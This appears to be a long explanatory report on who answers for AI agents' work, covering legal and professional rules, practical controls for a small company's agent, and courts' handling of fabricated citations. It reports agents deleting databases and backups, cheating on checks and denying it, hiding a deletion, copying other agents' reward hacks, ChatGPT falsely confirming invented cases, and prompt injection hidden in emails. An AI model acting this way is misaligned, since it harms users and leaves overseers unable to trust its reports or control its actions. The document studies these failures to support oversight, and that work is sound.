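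California will soon require more than a reasonable inquiry. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces a statute that was signed in September and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The statute bans court filings from including any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified". Courts may not fine the client for breaches of this ban, so the lawyer or the firm must pay any fine. Lawyers will also have to tell the court when they used generative AI on a document, and they may not delegate "the practice of law" to it. The new section does not define that phrase, so it is unclear how much of a case a lawyer may let an agent prepare.

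Most of a lawyer's other duties come from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and states adopt with changes. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and a comment to it extends this to the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer from *knowingly* making a false statement to a court. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains how these rules apply when an AI system invents a case. A lawyer who unknowingly files the fake case has failed in competence and diligence. Rule 3.3 applies if the lawyer learns, or has strong reason to suspect, that the case is false and keeps relying on it.

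The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, non-binding guidance issued in July 2024. Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, a guide from a legal software vendor, quotes its main points. The committee said the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For example, if a lawyer compares a sample of an AI tool's contract summaries with the originals and finds them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract. The committee was stricter about court papers, saying that lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations before submitting the papers, and that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can breach the separate rule against misrepresentation.

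### Supervising an assistant that is not a person

Model Rule 5.1 requires managers to make reasonable efforts to see that the firm's other lawyers follow the professional conduct rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to nonlawyers, such as secretaries and paralegals. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), a typical state version, requires a supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. Under the comments, the lawyer should instruct assistants in ethics and supervise them in a way that accounts for their lack of legal training and the absence of a professional body that can discipline them.

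These rules assume that the lawyer explains what confidentiality means to another person, who understands, asks when unsure and occasionally objects. A sole practitioner whose only assistant is an AI agent can write instructions for it, but has no colleague who might notice the lawyer's mistakes.

Lawyers disagree about whether Rule 5.3 covers software. Fucile (2024), in *Good Help*, reads it as a rule about people and places software under the duties of competence and confidentiality. A commentator in the National Law Review argues that Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make the duty to supervise "absolute", whether the assistant is a junior lawyer or an AI agent, but both rules require only reasonable efforts. The ABA's committee took a middle position by extending the ideas in Rule 5.3 to AI providers and tools without calling the tool a nonlawyer assistant. The Arkansas Supreme Court has proposed changing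 "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title and adding that the use of non-human assistance does not excuse a violation.

In a footnote to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bar's ethics committee notes that the duty of competence itself (Rule 1.1) requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents". This seems the most workable answer for a sole practitioner, because the rule applies whether or not the lawyer has any staff. Under the guidance, the lawyer must understand when the agent can act without prompting and what data it can reach. The lawyer must also limit its access to client files and add controls as it gets more autonomy. The agent may help draft a pleading but may not file one or communicate with the court by itself.

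The choice of rule affects how a disciplinary body would assess a mistake. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm but did nothing. Poor supervision is a separate breach. An AI agent cannot commit professional misconduct, so the disciplinary body would consider only whether the lawyer took enough care.

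A case that Fucile describes suggests that not knowing about a fraud does little to protect a lawyer from discipline. A sole practitioner in Washington State left the bookkeeping to an assistant, who ran a cheque fraud through the account that held clients' money. The lawyer neither took part in the fraud nor knew about it, but the state's Supreme Court disciplined him in 2008 because he had "completely abdicated all responsibility" for the account's ethical requirements. A lawyer who gives an AI agent the login to such an account and never reads the statements would be in much the same position.

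Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, doubts that verification works for agents. The State Bar has proposed a comment to Rule 1.1 under which lawyers must verify "any output". An agent may take many steps to produce a brief, and checking only the brief could miss an error made along the way. Retracing every step would mean doing the work again. Stephens works for a company that sells technology to lawyers, but the difficulty is real. It is less serious for citations, quotations and facts, because a lawyer can check these against the sources without knowing how the agent found them. Omissions are harder to catch, because the finished brief would not show that the agent had found a contrary case and dropped it.

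### Engineers' seals and auditors' names

American states license engineers who offer their services to the public, and a licensed engineer seals the drawings for a bridge or a school roof. The engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which many states draw on, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing drawings someone else has prepared is not enough if the engineer was not involved in the design.

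This is stricter than Rule 11, which lets a lawyer sign a brief that someone else drafted if the lawyer checks it properly. An engineer who asks an agent for a complete design and carefully reviews it afterward may still not have been in responsible charge. In Case 24-02, the society's ethics board considered an engineer who used AI-assisted software to produce plans and reviewed them only briefly. The client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected to the engineer's lack of oversight, not to the software.

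British auditors have a more limited kind of personal accountability. When a firm audits a company, one individual must sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. That person must be a "Responsible Individual", someone the firm has authorized to take charge of audits under its professional body's rules. Under the Companies Act 2006, being named does not add to the person's civil liability. They still risk professional discipline, and they commit a crime if they knowingly or recklessly cause the report to contain something materially misleading. A rule can therefore make one person accountable for the work without making them pay for every loss, which is relevant when a small company decides who should answer for its agent.

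A named signatory does not guarantee that anyone has tested the tools. In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, published guidance on documenting the use of AI in audits. The guidance leaves responsibility for an audit with the people who run it. In a review released at the same time, the Council found that the largest firms were not formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality.

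### Negligence in using AI, and in not using it

Clients can sue professionals for negligence as well as complain to a regulator. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement lists ways a professional could be negligent with AI, including choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate the tool beforehand and failing to check its output for invented material. The Taskforce also thinks a professional could be negligent for *not* using AI. Under the test quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, a court would ask whether a reasonable professional "of a comparable rank/specialism" ought to have used AI for the task. The answer would depend on professional guidance and expert evidence. The test does not mention the size of the practice, so a sole practitioner may not be able to use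 a small budget as a defense.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. According to the firm, English courts would still apply the *Bolam* test, under which doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. The same test protects a doctor who reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong. The patient would then have to claim against the tool's developer or supplier, and may have no good claim against them either. The firm advises doctors to record why they used the tool, what prompt they gave it and why they agreed with the answer.

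American regulators have been more reluctant to make AI compulsory. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) includes guidelines that Rhode Island's Supreme Court adopted in June. Rhode Island lawyers must understand what generative AI can and cannot do, but they do not have to use it. The judges compare generative AI with email, which began as a novelty and became something clients could expect, and think clients may come to expect AI too.

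For now, careless use of AI is probably a larger risk than failing to use it. A client who sues over a failure to use AI needs experts to testify that competent peers were using it for that task. The client must also prove what the system would have produced, which may be impossible if the vendor has since replaced the model.

### Why courts have not recognized computer malpractice

The software engineer at the booking company has none of these duties, because most software engineers hold no licence. American states exempt many engineers who work on their employer's own products from licensing. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and the National Council of Examiners introduced a software exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it before the Council discontinued it in 2019.

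Customers have tried to sue computer suppliers for malpractice. The leading case is *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979). Chatlos, a New Jersey manufacturer, paid for a computer system that never performed several of its promised functions, including inventory control. It asked a federal court to hold the seller to a professional's standard of care. The court declined to create a new tort, reasoning that work does not carry greater potential liability just because it is complex and important to business. Chatlos still won about $200,000 for breach of warranty.

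Most courts since then have agreed. In 2001, New York's highest court held that insurance brokers were not professionals, and listed the qualities it looks for in a profession: extensive formal training, a licence, a code of conduct stricter than the ordinary standards of the marketplace, and a system of discipline. Software engineering involves some formal training, but the other three are largely absent for most practitioners. Courts also point out that business customers can negotiate a contract. The reasoning is slightly circular, since software engineers escape professional liability partly because no state has made them a profession, but it gives judges a clear way to decide who counts as a professional.

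A few courts have disagreed. An Indiana appeals court held in 1986 that people who offer programming skills for hire must have and use the skill of an ordinary practitioner. Three years later, a federal appeals court let a jury hold the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to a professional standard after it helped a client buy an unsuitable computer system. The firm's own guidelines had incorporated standards from the accountants' professional body, so the case is better evidence about accountants than about programmers. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had grounded thousands of flights. The ruling was not about malpractice, and Delta sued the company, not the engineers who wrote the update.

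Being classed as a professional could put the engineer's savings at risk. In many American states, a professional owes clients a duty independent of the contract, so a malpractice claim can recover purely financial losses that an ordinary negligence claim cannot. If courts recognized computer malpractice, a music school that lost a term of bookings would have a better chance of winning a suit against her personally.

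### Whether to license people who deploy agents

One argument for licensing is that it would give the engineer some power to refuse. If the founder wants the agent live by Monday and the engineer thinks its access is too broad, she can only object, and the founder can overrule her. A structural engineer can decline to seal the drawings, and the client knows that another engineer who seals them also risks losing their licence. Licensing would also set a minimum level of knowledge and allow discipline after a near miss, when nobody has a loss to sue over.

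The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it considered licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. Much of that objection applies more strongly to AI agents. A licensing exam needs a settled body of knowledge, but people have been deploying agents widely for only a few years, on models that vendors replace every few months. Nobody can calculate what an agent will do with an unusual email the way a structural engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear. A licensed deployer might therefore sign for behaviour they could not have predicted, which would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

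A rule that only licence holders may deploy agents would also stop most five-person companies from using them, or lead those companies to pay an outsider to sign off without reviewing the agent. The rule would apply equally to an agent that sorts email and one that adjusts the dose on an infusion pump.

General licensing therefore looks like a poor fit for now. A narrower rule would require a licence holder to be in charge of any agent doing work that already requires a licence. Existing professional rules largely do this. The case for a new licence is strongest for dangerous work that no profession covers, such as running software that many hospitals or power companies depend on. Whether personal duties of this kind make people more careful is a separate empirical question.

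### A test for each task

The booking company can check, for each of its agent's tasks, whether any rule requires a named professional to answer for it. An easy way to find out is to imagine a person doing the task by hand. If that person would need a licence or have to sign for the work, the requirement still applies when an agent does it.

Whether a task requires a professional can depend on who it is for. A company may usually draft its own contracts, but in California it may not advise a customer, such as a music school, on the customer's legal rights unless a lawyer is responsible for the advice. A rule may also name someone who is not a professional, such as a director. If a rule requires a professional, the company should check that this person has the time to review the work and the authority to stop it.

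| Task for the agent | Does a rule require a named professional? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a double payment | No | Choose somebody to answer for refunds |
| Release a new version of the software | No | Choose somebody to answer for releases |
| Tell a school whether it can lawfully dismiss a teacher | Yes in California; usually not in England | Block the agent from answering, and suggest that the school ask a lawyer |
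| Draft a claim against a school that has not paid | Yes in California's ordinary courts, where a company needs a lawyer; no in small claims court | Have the lawyer check every citation and sign |
| Prepare the annual accounts of a British company | Usually not, because most small companies need no audit, but a director must sign the balance sheet | Have the founder read the accounts before signing |
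| Help decide which children get places at a music school in the EU | No licence, but the AI Act's oversight duty may apply | Assign a competent person with authority to overrule the agent |

Nearly all of this agent's work is refunds, customer emails and software releases. No professional rule assigns responsibility for these tasks to anyone, so the founder and the engineer have to decide who is responsible for each.

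## Dividing one engineer's roles, limiting the agent and keeping records

The booking company will probably have to pay for whatever its agent breaks, so it already has a reason to be careful, and its founder might object that there is little to decide. DeBardeleben partly agrees, because nobody tries to hold an autopilot accountable either, and the law deals with the people and firms behind it. But liability usually arrives after the damage, and to prevent it, DeBardeleben argues, an organization's accountability has to be "translated into the deployment before the action occurs". A founder who wants to avoid losing $9,000 on a mistaken refund needs somebody to set a limit in the payment system before the agent runs.

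DeBardeleben would set stricter limits on an agent the more it can change and the harder those changes are to undo, so an agent that only reads and summarizes would need very few. The booking company can work out its own limits in six steps: list the agent's actions, sort them into classes, name an owner for each class, restrict what the agent's keys can access, choose which actions need approval, and decide who can stop the agent.

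### Listing and sorting the agent's actions

The list should include every action the agent's keys permit, even those nobody has asked for. For example, the database key may allow the agent to erase a whole database, even if the engineer's instructions never mention it. She can build the list from the agent's tools and the permissions page for each key. She should also ask her colleagues whether they have set up their own agents.

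For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who govern AI at large companies and surveyed 370 executives. Almost all the interviewees agreed that a company has to start with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Some of the companies they describe have thousands of agents, but a five-person company can keep its inventory in a spreadsheet with a few rows.

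The company can sort the list by whether it can undo each action without outside help and who suffers if the action is wrong. Suppose the agent takes about 300 actions on a normal day, and one of the two people who look after customers acts as customer lead.

| Action | Times a day | Can the company undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up bookings, payments and emails | 190 | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Schools and pupils, if it leaks | Engineer |
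| Sort emails and save draft replies | 40 | Yes | Almost nobody | Customer lead |
| Send routine replies, such as lesson times | 35 | Usually, with a second email | Schools and parents | Customer lead |
| Change a booking at a school's request | 15 | Yes, from the change history | Schools and parents | Customer lead |
| Put a new version on the test system | 8 | Yes | Nobody outside the company | Engineer |
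| Issue a refund | 6 | Only if the recipient returns the money | The company | Bookkeeper |
| Send a message that promises money or criticizes a person | 4 | No | The company, or the person criticized | Customer lead |
| Release a new version to customers | 1 | The code, yes; data it has changed, perhaps not | Every school | Engineer |
| Delete a school's old records | 1 | No | That school | Founder |

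The last four rows hold the 12 actions that the company cannot reliably undo by itself. Some of the sorting is debatable. Nobody can unsend an email, but a second one can correct a wrong lesson time if it arrives before the lesson. Looking things up can also cause harm if the agent pastes one school's pupil list into a reply to another school.

Public complaints about agents give some support for concentrating on a few actions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 incidents that users reported online. About 79% did no damage or caused a loss that users could recover from, 17.1% took real effort or money to recover from, and 3.4% were irreversible or critical. Destructive actions, such as deleting files, occurred in 17.2%. Nobody verified the reports, an AI model sorted them, and people are more likely to post about a wiped disk than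 a badly named file. The company therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own agent will fail, but they suggest that most failures are easy to fix.

### Naming owners and narrowing the keys

An owner decides what the agent may do within one class of actions, is the first to hear about mistakes and can have the settings changed. The bookkeeper makes a better owner for refunds than the engineer who built the refund tool, because the bookkeeper knows which payments look odd. The bookkeeper then needs control over the refund limit. If only the engineer can change it, the bookkeeper could become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for mistakes they had little power to prevent. Each owner also needs a deputy to cover holidays.

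The agent's access should then match the list. Many agents have all the access of the person who created them. Elsayed and Jones quote a healthcare governance specialist who pointed out that someone without access to patient records could reach them through the agent of a colleague who has access. At the booking company, the engineer can see teachers' bank details. If the agent runs under her login and the sales staff can ask it questions, they can see those details too.

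She should instead give the agent its own account, with a separate key for each job. One key lets the agent read bookings but not bank details. Another lets it put code on the test system. A third lets it file a refund request, which only the bookkeeper's login can complete. If somebody tricks the agent while it is reading email, they can do only what the email job's key permits.

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which covers the data a system may see, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. Action control applies when the system acts, and keys often provide only a coarse form of it. If the payment company's keys permit either all refunds or none, the engineer can write a small program that holds the key and refuses any refund above $100 or to a card other than the one that paid. The agent can issue refunds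 only through this program, so the $100 limit no longer depends on the model following an instruction. The bookkeeper can issue larger refunds by hand.

The agent also shouldn't run on the engineer's own laptop, where it could find her other keys. The usual alternative is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's coding agent, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. For one agent with a few tools, configuring a sandbox is probably worth the work.

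### Choosing which actions need approval

Reviewing each of the 300 actions for two minutes would take ten hours a day. Reviewing only the 12 irreversible ones, at five minutes each, would take one hour. The company can also split that hour, with the bookkeeper spending 30 minutes on six refunds, the customer lead 20 minutes on four messages and the founder 10 minutes on the release and the deletion.

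The founder and the engineer should each be asked only what they can answer. The founder can't judge the code in a new version, but can check that it ran on the test system, that a backup from the last hour exists and that no school is in the middle of enrolling pupils. Only the engineer understands the code, so no one should treat the founder's approval as a review of it.

The approval step has to be outside the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions, can contain approval checkpoints. A checkpoint there holds the refund request until a person responds, even if the model ignores its instructions. If nobody responds, the request should lapse or wait. A school that writes at three in the morning then gets its money later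 that morning, which seems a reasonable delay.

Reviewing fewer actions should also make each review better, because people who see a long series of requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that an attentive user would approve too.

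An experiment by Anthropic, reported by the software blog Hyrax, is more informative. Testers working through permission prompts blocked 143 of 1,053 disguised dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. If one person at the booking company approved all 300 actions in a sitting, they would make 250 of those decisions after the fiftieth prompt.

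Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used its data to justify making automatic checking the default for many customers. A disguised command is also harder to spot than most honest errors. Still, reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were fresh, which is a reason to doubt that fewer prompts will be enough.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. Another possible explanation is that plans contain more to disagree with. If Hyrax is right, though, the bookkeeper should get one request that covers the whole job, with the evidence attached, rather than a prompt for each step.

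The five minutes also have to be spent on something other than the agent's own summary. If the bookkeeper opens the payment company's website and looks at the dates on both $90 payments, they may see that the second was for April. An automatic classifier would probably miss this, because a $90 refund to a regular customer doesn't look dangerous. A classifier is more useful for the engineer's work, where one command can erase a disk, but in Anthropic's test it still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

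Elsayed and Jones report that regulators place responsibility on the deployer, while some practitioners say a deployer can hardly watch every agent and every decision. In their survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block an agent as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, they give only the share who chose the top rating, 40%, so the figures don't show that executives value it less. The survey also records only executives' opinions and doesn't measure how well any of these controls work.

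The booking company can manage 12 approvals a day. With ten times as many customers, the agent might take 3,000 actions a day, and the 120 irreversible ones would need ten hours of review. The company would then have to hire people, make irreversible actions reversible, or let some of them go ahead unreviewed. If it chooses the last, the founder should make that decision and write it down, so that it doesn't happen by default when a tired bookkeeper starts approving actions without checking them.

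### Deciding who can stop the agent

Elsayed and Jones found that practitioners were especially afraid of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to stop them. In a small company the owner is usually clear, but she may be unreachable, so at least two people should be able to stop the agent. The customer lead is a good choice for the second, because customers will probably complain before the engineer notices the problem in the logs.

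DeBardeleben recommends having a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent itself. Typing "stop" into its chat window doesn't qualify, because the model has to process the message and the software may already have queued the next action. The customer lead needs a page with links to the payment system, the database and the email service, each of which should have a button that disables the agent's key. The engineer should note any job that is dangerous to interrupt, such as a half-finished change to the database, and explain how to recover if it is interrupted.

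The customer lead should be free to stop the agent without asking anyone, and the founder should promise not to blame them for a false alarm. A needless stop might leave email unanswered for an afternoon, but stopping too late might lose a term's bookings. Restarting can be slower. The engineer explains what went wrong, the owner of the affected class agrees to the fix, and the founder decides whether to restart.

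### Substitutes for a second engineer

The six steps move most approvals away from the engineer, but she still builds the agent, issues its keys and runs it. This is allowed for in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies and many companies also use. Under its control AC-5, an organization identifies the duties that need different people and sets access permissions to support the separation. For example, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. When an organization cannot apply a control as written, NIST accepts a compensating control that gives equivalent or comparable protection.

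COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies, published guidance for smaller public companies in 2006. If a company has too few people to separate duties, COSO suggests that managers read detailed transaction reports, check selected transactions against the supporting documents, count assets and check reconciliations (comparisons of two records of the same money). The booking company's founder could do this for refunds in an hour or two each month. But COSO was writing about financial reporting, and these checks all find problems afterward, which is fine for a wrong ledger entry but does little for a deleted database unless the company can still reverse the deletion when somebody notices.

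**Delayed deletion** gives people time to notice a mistake. When the agent deletes a school's records, the software only hides them, and a separate program erases them 30 days later. If the school needs them, it will probably call within a day or two. The delay doesn't help if the agent overwrites a record with wrong information, or if nobody opens the record for two months. An agent with an administrator's key could also bypass the delay and erase the records. If the agent has no such key, the company can take deletions off its list of irreversible actions, which saves the founder five minutes a day.

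**Backups under separate credentials** let the company recover overwritten records or a whole lost database. The backup service copies the database every night into an account whose login only the founder holds, so neither the agent nor the engineer can delete the copies. This separation matters because agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, two small organizations, deleted live databases and their backups together. The company still loses anything entered after the last copy, such as 14 hours of bookings if the copy runs at 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 4 p.m. Backups also cannot bring back money or emails already sent. A backup that nobody has ever restored may not work, so the founder should watch the engineer restore one to an empty machine every few months.

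The bookkeeper's approval of refunds and the customer lead's approval of sensitive messages are also compensating controls. They catch a strange payee, a wrong amount or a promise the company can't keep, and would almost certainly have caught the $9,000 refund. They don't catch technical faults. If a bug makes the agent request the same refund twice, a week apart, the bookkeeper may approve both. The engineer can also bypass the refund approval if she knows the bookkeeper's password, even if she only uses it to help on a busy day.

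**A periodic outside review** is the only one of these measures that tests the engineer's technical assumptions. A freelance engineer could spend a day each quarter reading the keys' permissions, the agent's instructions and a sample of its log. A reviewer who didn't share the engineer's belief that the payment company caps refunds at $100 would probably look it up. DeBardeleben also recommends checking for slow drift, in which an agent's authority grows by small steps that each look reasonable. The engineer might raise the refund limit to $500 for a summer festival and forget to lower it, and a reviewer who compared this quarter's permissions with last quarter's would see the change. But the agent takes about 27,000 actions in 90 days, and the reviewer can read only a few hundred of them. A dangerous setting can also last three months before anyone looks. The reviewer should have their own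 read-only login, because an export that the engineer prepares will reflect what she thinks is important.

The company might also use a second AI agent as a reviewer, which could check every action cheaply. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reasons to set this up carefully. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, Vaid tested whether cheating spreads among agents that share their work. Cheating here means passing an automatic check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

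A reviewer that only labels bad work as rejected leaves an example for other agents to copy. It would be safer for the software to remove rejected work from what the agents read next and keep it in a log for people. Moving an agent to another task may not stop it from cheating. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The engineer can start each task with an agent that has no memory of earlier attempts.

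### What to record about each action

When something goes wrong, the company needs to know which agent acted, on whose instruction, with which key and with whose approval. Under NIST's catalogue, audit records should cover what happened, when and where, the source and outcome, and the people or systems involved. The record of an approved action by an AI agent needs a little more detail. The entry for the double payment might look like this.

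| Field | Entry for one refund |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 April, 10:42 |
| Agent identity | Refund agent; version 14 of its instructions; name and exact version of the model |
| Instruction | The school's email, and the standing rule on double payments |
| Action requested | Return the second $90 payment to the card that paid it |
| Credential | Refund-request key, limited to $100 (the key's name, never the key itself) |
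| Approver | The bookkeeper, through their own login, at 10:58 |
| What the approver could see | The email, both amounts and the agent's summary, but not the payment dates |
| Result | The payment company's confirmation number and the new balance |

Companies are most likely to leave out of their records what the approver could see. Suppose the school rings in May to say that its April lessons now show as unpaid. If the entry gave only the approver's name, the founder would conclude that the bookkeeper had been careless. The full entry shows that the dates weren't on the screen, so the engineer should change the screen. If the dates had been there, it would be fair for the founder to question the bookkeeper.

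Interviewees told Elsayed and Jones that they also wanted to know how the agent had authenticated and which permissions were active at the time. The permissions page shows only the current settings, and the engineer may have reduced the key's permissions soon after the accident. Darapaneni and colleagues would add a log entry each time one agent hands work to another. Some interviewees called traces of the agent's reasoning and tool calls a "gold-mine" for debugging.

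The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than a record made by other software. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated in some runs, and most would not admit it when asked. The harness should therefore log each action as it carries it out, and record the result from the payment company's response rather than from the agent's later report.

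The evidence that logs catch misbehaviour is fairly encouraging. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. However, such a collection is less likely to include agents that successfully erased their traces. The company should keep the log in an account where the agent can add entries but not change them, and the founder should hold the administrator's login. Because the entries contain customers' emails and payment details, the company also has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

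Shared credentials can prevent an otherwise good log from showing who acted. Many online services charge for each user, so a small company may buy one administrator login and share it. If the booking company did this, the payment company's log would show only that "admin" issued the $9,000 refund at 3:12 a.m. That could be the founder, the bookkeeper, the engineer, the agent or a former freelancer who still has the password. The booking company's own log might help identify which one, but only if the agent was the sole user of that login at night.

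Sharing a login can also link an action to the wrong person. If the agent runs under the engineer's account, its refunds and emails appear to be hers. This could hurt her in a dispute over who approved a defamatory message. Giving the agent and each employee separate accounts fixes most of the problem for the price of a few extra subscriptions. Where people have to share an account, NIST's catalogue requires each of them to identify themselves before using it.

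### Recording the choice of model

The engineer probably chose the agent's model herself, perhaps because she had used it before. The choice affects how often the agent takes shortcuts, so the founder should know about it. The company should write down which model and version it uses, who chose it, what evidence they had and what would make them change it.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The booking company's agent could do something similar if it had to make room in a full database.

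Cheating rates differed widely among the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are good enough to rule out the worst models for unsupervised work, but not to choose among the best. Each is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the leading models' or to Neon's. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for the engineer to judge whether the tests resemble her agent's work. Gray Swan pays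 for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The company can't multiply 0.8% by its number of tasks to predict how often its agent will cheat, because other tests found different rates. Constantin reports that in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of older models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automatic monitor misses some cheating. Vaid's results also suggest that an agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more once it can see other agents' work.

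A low cheating rate also doesn't protect against outsiders. The booking agent reads emails from strangers, who could hide instructions in them, such as a line telling it to refund every payment since January. This is called prompt injection. According to Faisal, models rank quite differently on Gray Swan's prompt injection test than on cheating, with Google's newest Gemini models among the strongest. For an agent that mostly reads email, resistance to prompt injection may matter more than a difference of a few percentage points in cheating rate.

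The agent's access may matter more than either. DeBardeleben suggests that a modest model with narrow access and a reviewer may be safer in practice than a stronger one with direct access and sparse logs. If the agent had a $100 limit and needed the bookkeeper's approval, even a model that cheats often could not easily lose $9,000.

The engineer can also test models on the company's own work. She could run each candidate five times on each of 20 old emails for which she knows the right response, including one about two $90 payments for different months. The repeats are needed because a model that can do a task may still not do it consistently, as Reid and colleagues point out. A hundred runs won't reveal rare failures, but they will show whether a model regularly and wrongly refunds the April payment. She should save the emails and results, and repeat the test whenever the vendor replaces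 the model.

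## Verifying and signing an agent's work: what courts have punished

Unlike the booking company's engineer, a lawyer can check everything an agent has written before signing it. Since 2023, judges have issued hundreds of decisions about filings that nobody checked properly. These decisions show in unusual detail how courts hold individuals responsible for AI output. Many of the lawyers used a chatbot or a research tool rather than an agent, but a lawyer who signs an agent's draft must do the same checking.

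### How a fabricated citation reaches a court

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case or quotation that an AI system invented. American citations follow a pattern that is easy to imitate. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which collects appeals court decisions. A language model can produce a believable name, volume and page for a case that never existed.

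The best-known example is a 2023 case about a passenger, Roberto Mata, who said a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline argued that he had sued too late. The judge, Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, traces what happened next:

1. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases, but his firm's research subscription had limited access to them. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine".
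2. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and then asked for cases that said so. ChatGPT made them up.
3. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar, and did not look at any of the cases.
4. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them.

Either lawyer could have stopped this by typing the citations into a free legal website. Schwartz searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and could not find it, but he kept relying on it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the reply that it was. A model that invented a case can also falsely confirm it, so the lawyer has to check the citation against a source the model did not write.

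Checking that a cited case exists catches only some of the errors in court filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts these errors into five types, each of which calls for a different check.

| Error | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| No such case exists | Look up the citation number in a legal database |
| The name and the number belong to different cases | Compare the name, court and year with the citation |
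| The page number is wrong | Open the cited page |
| The quotation is not in the opinion | Search the opinion for the exact words |
| The case does not support the claim | Read the relevant part of the opinion |

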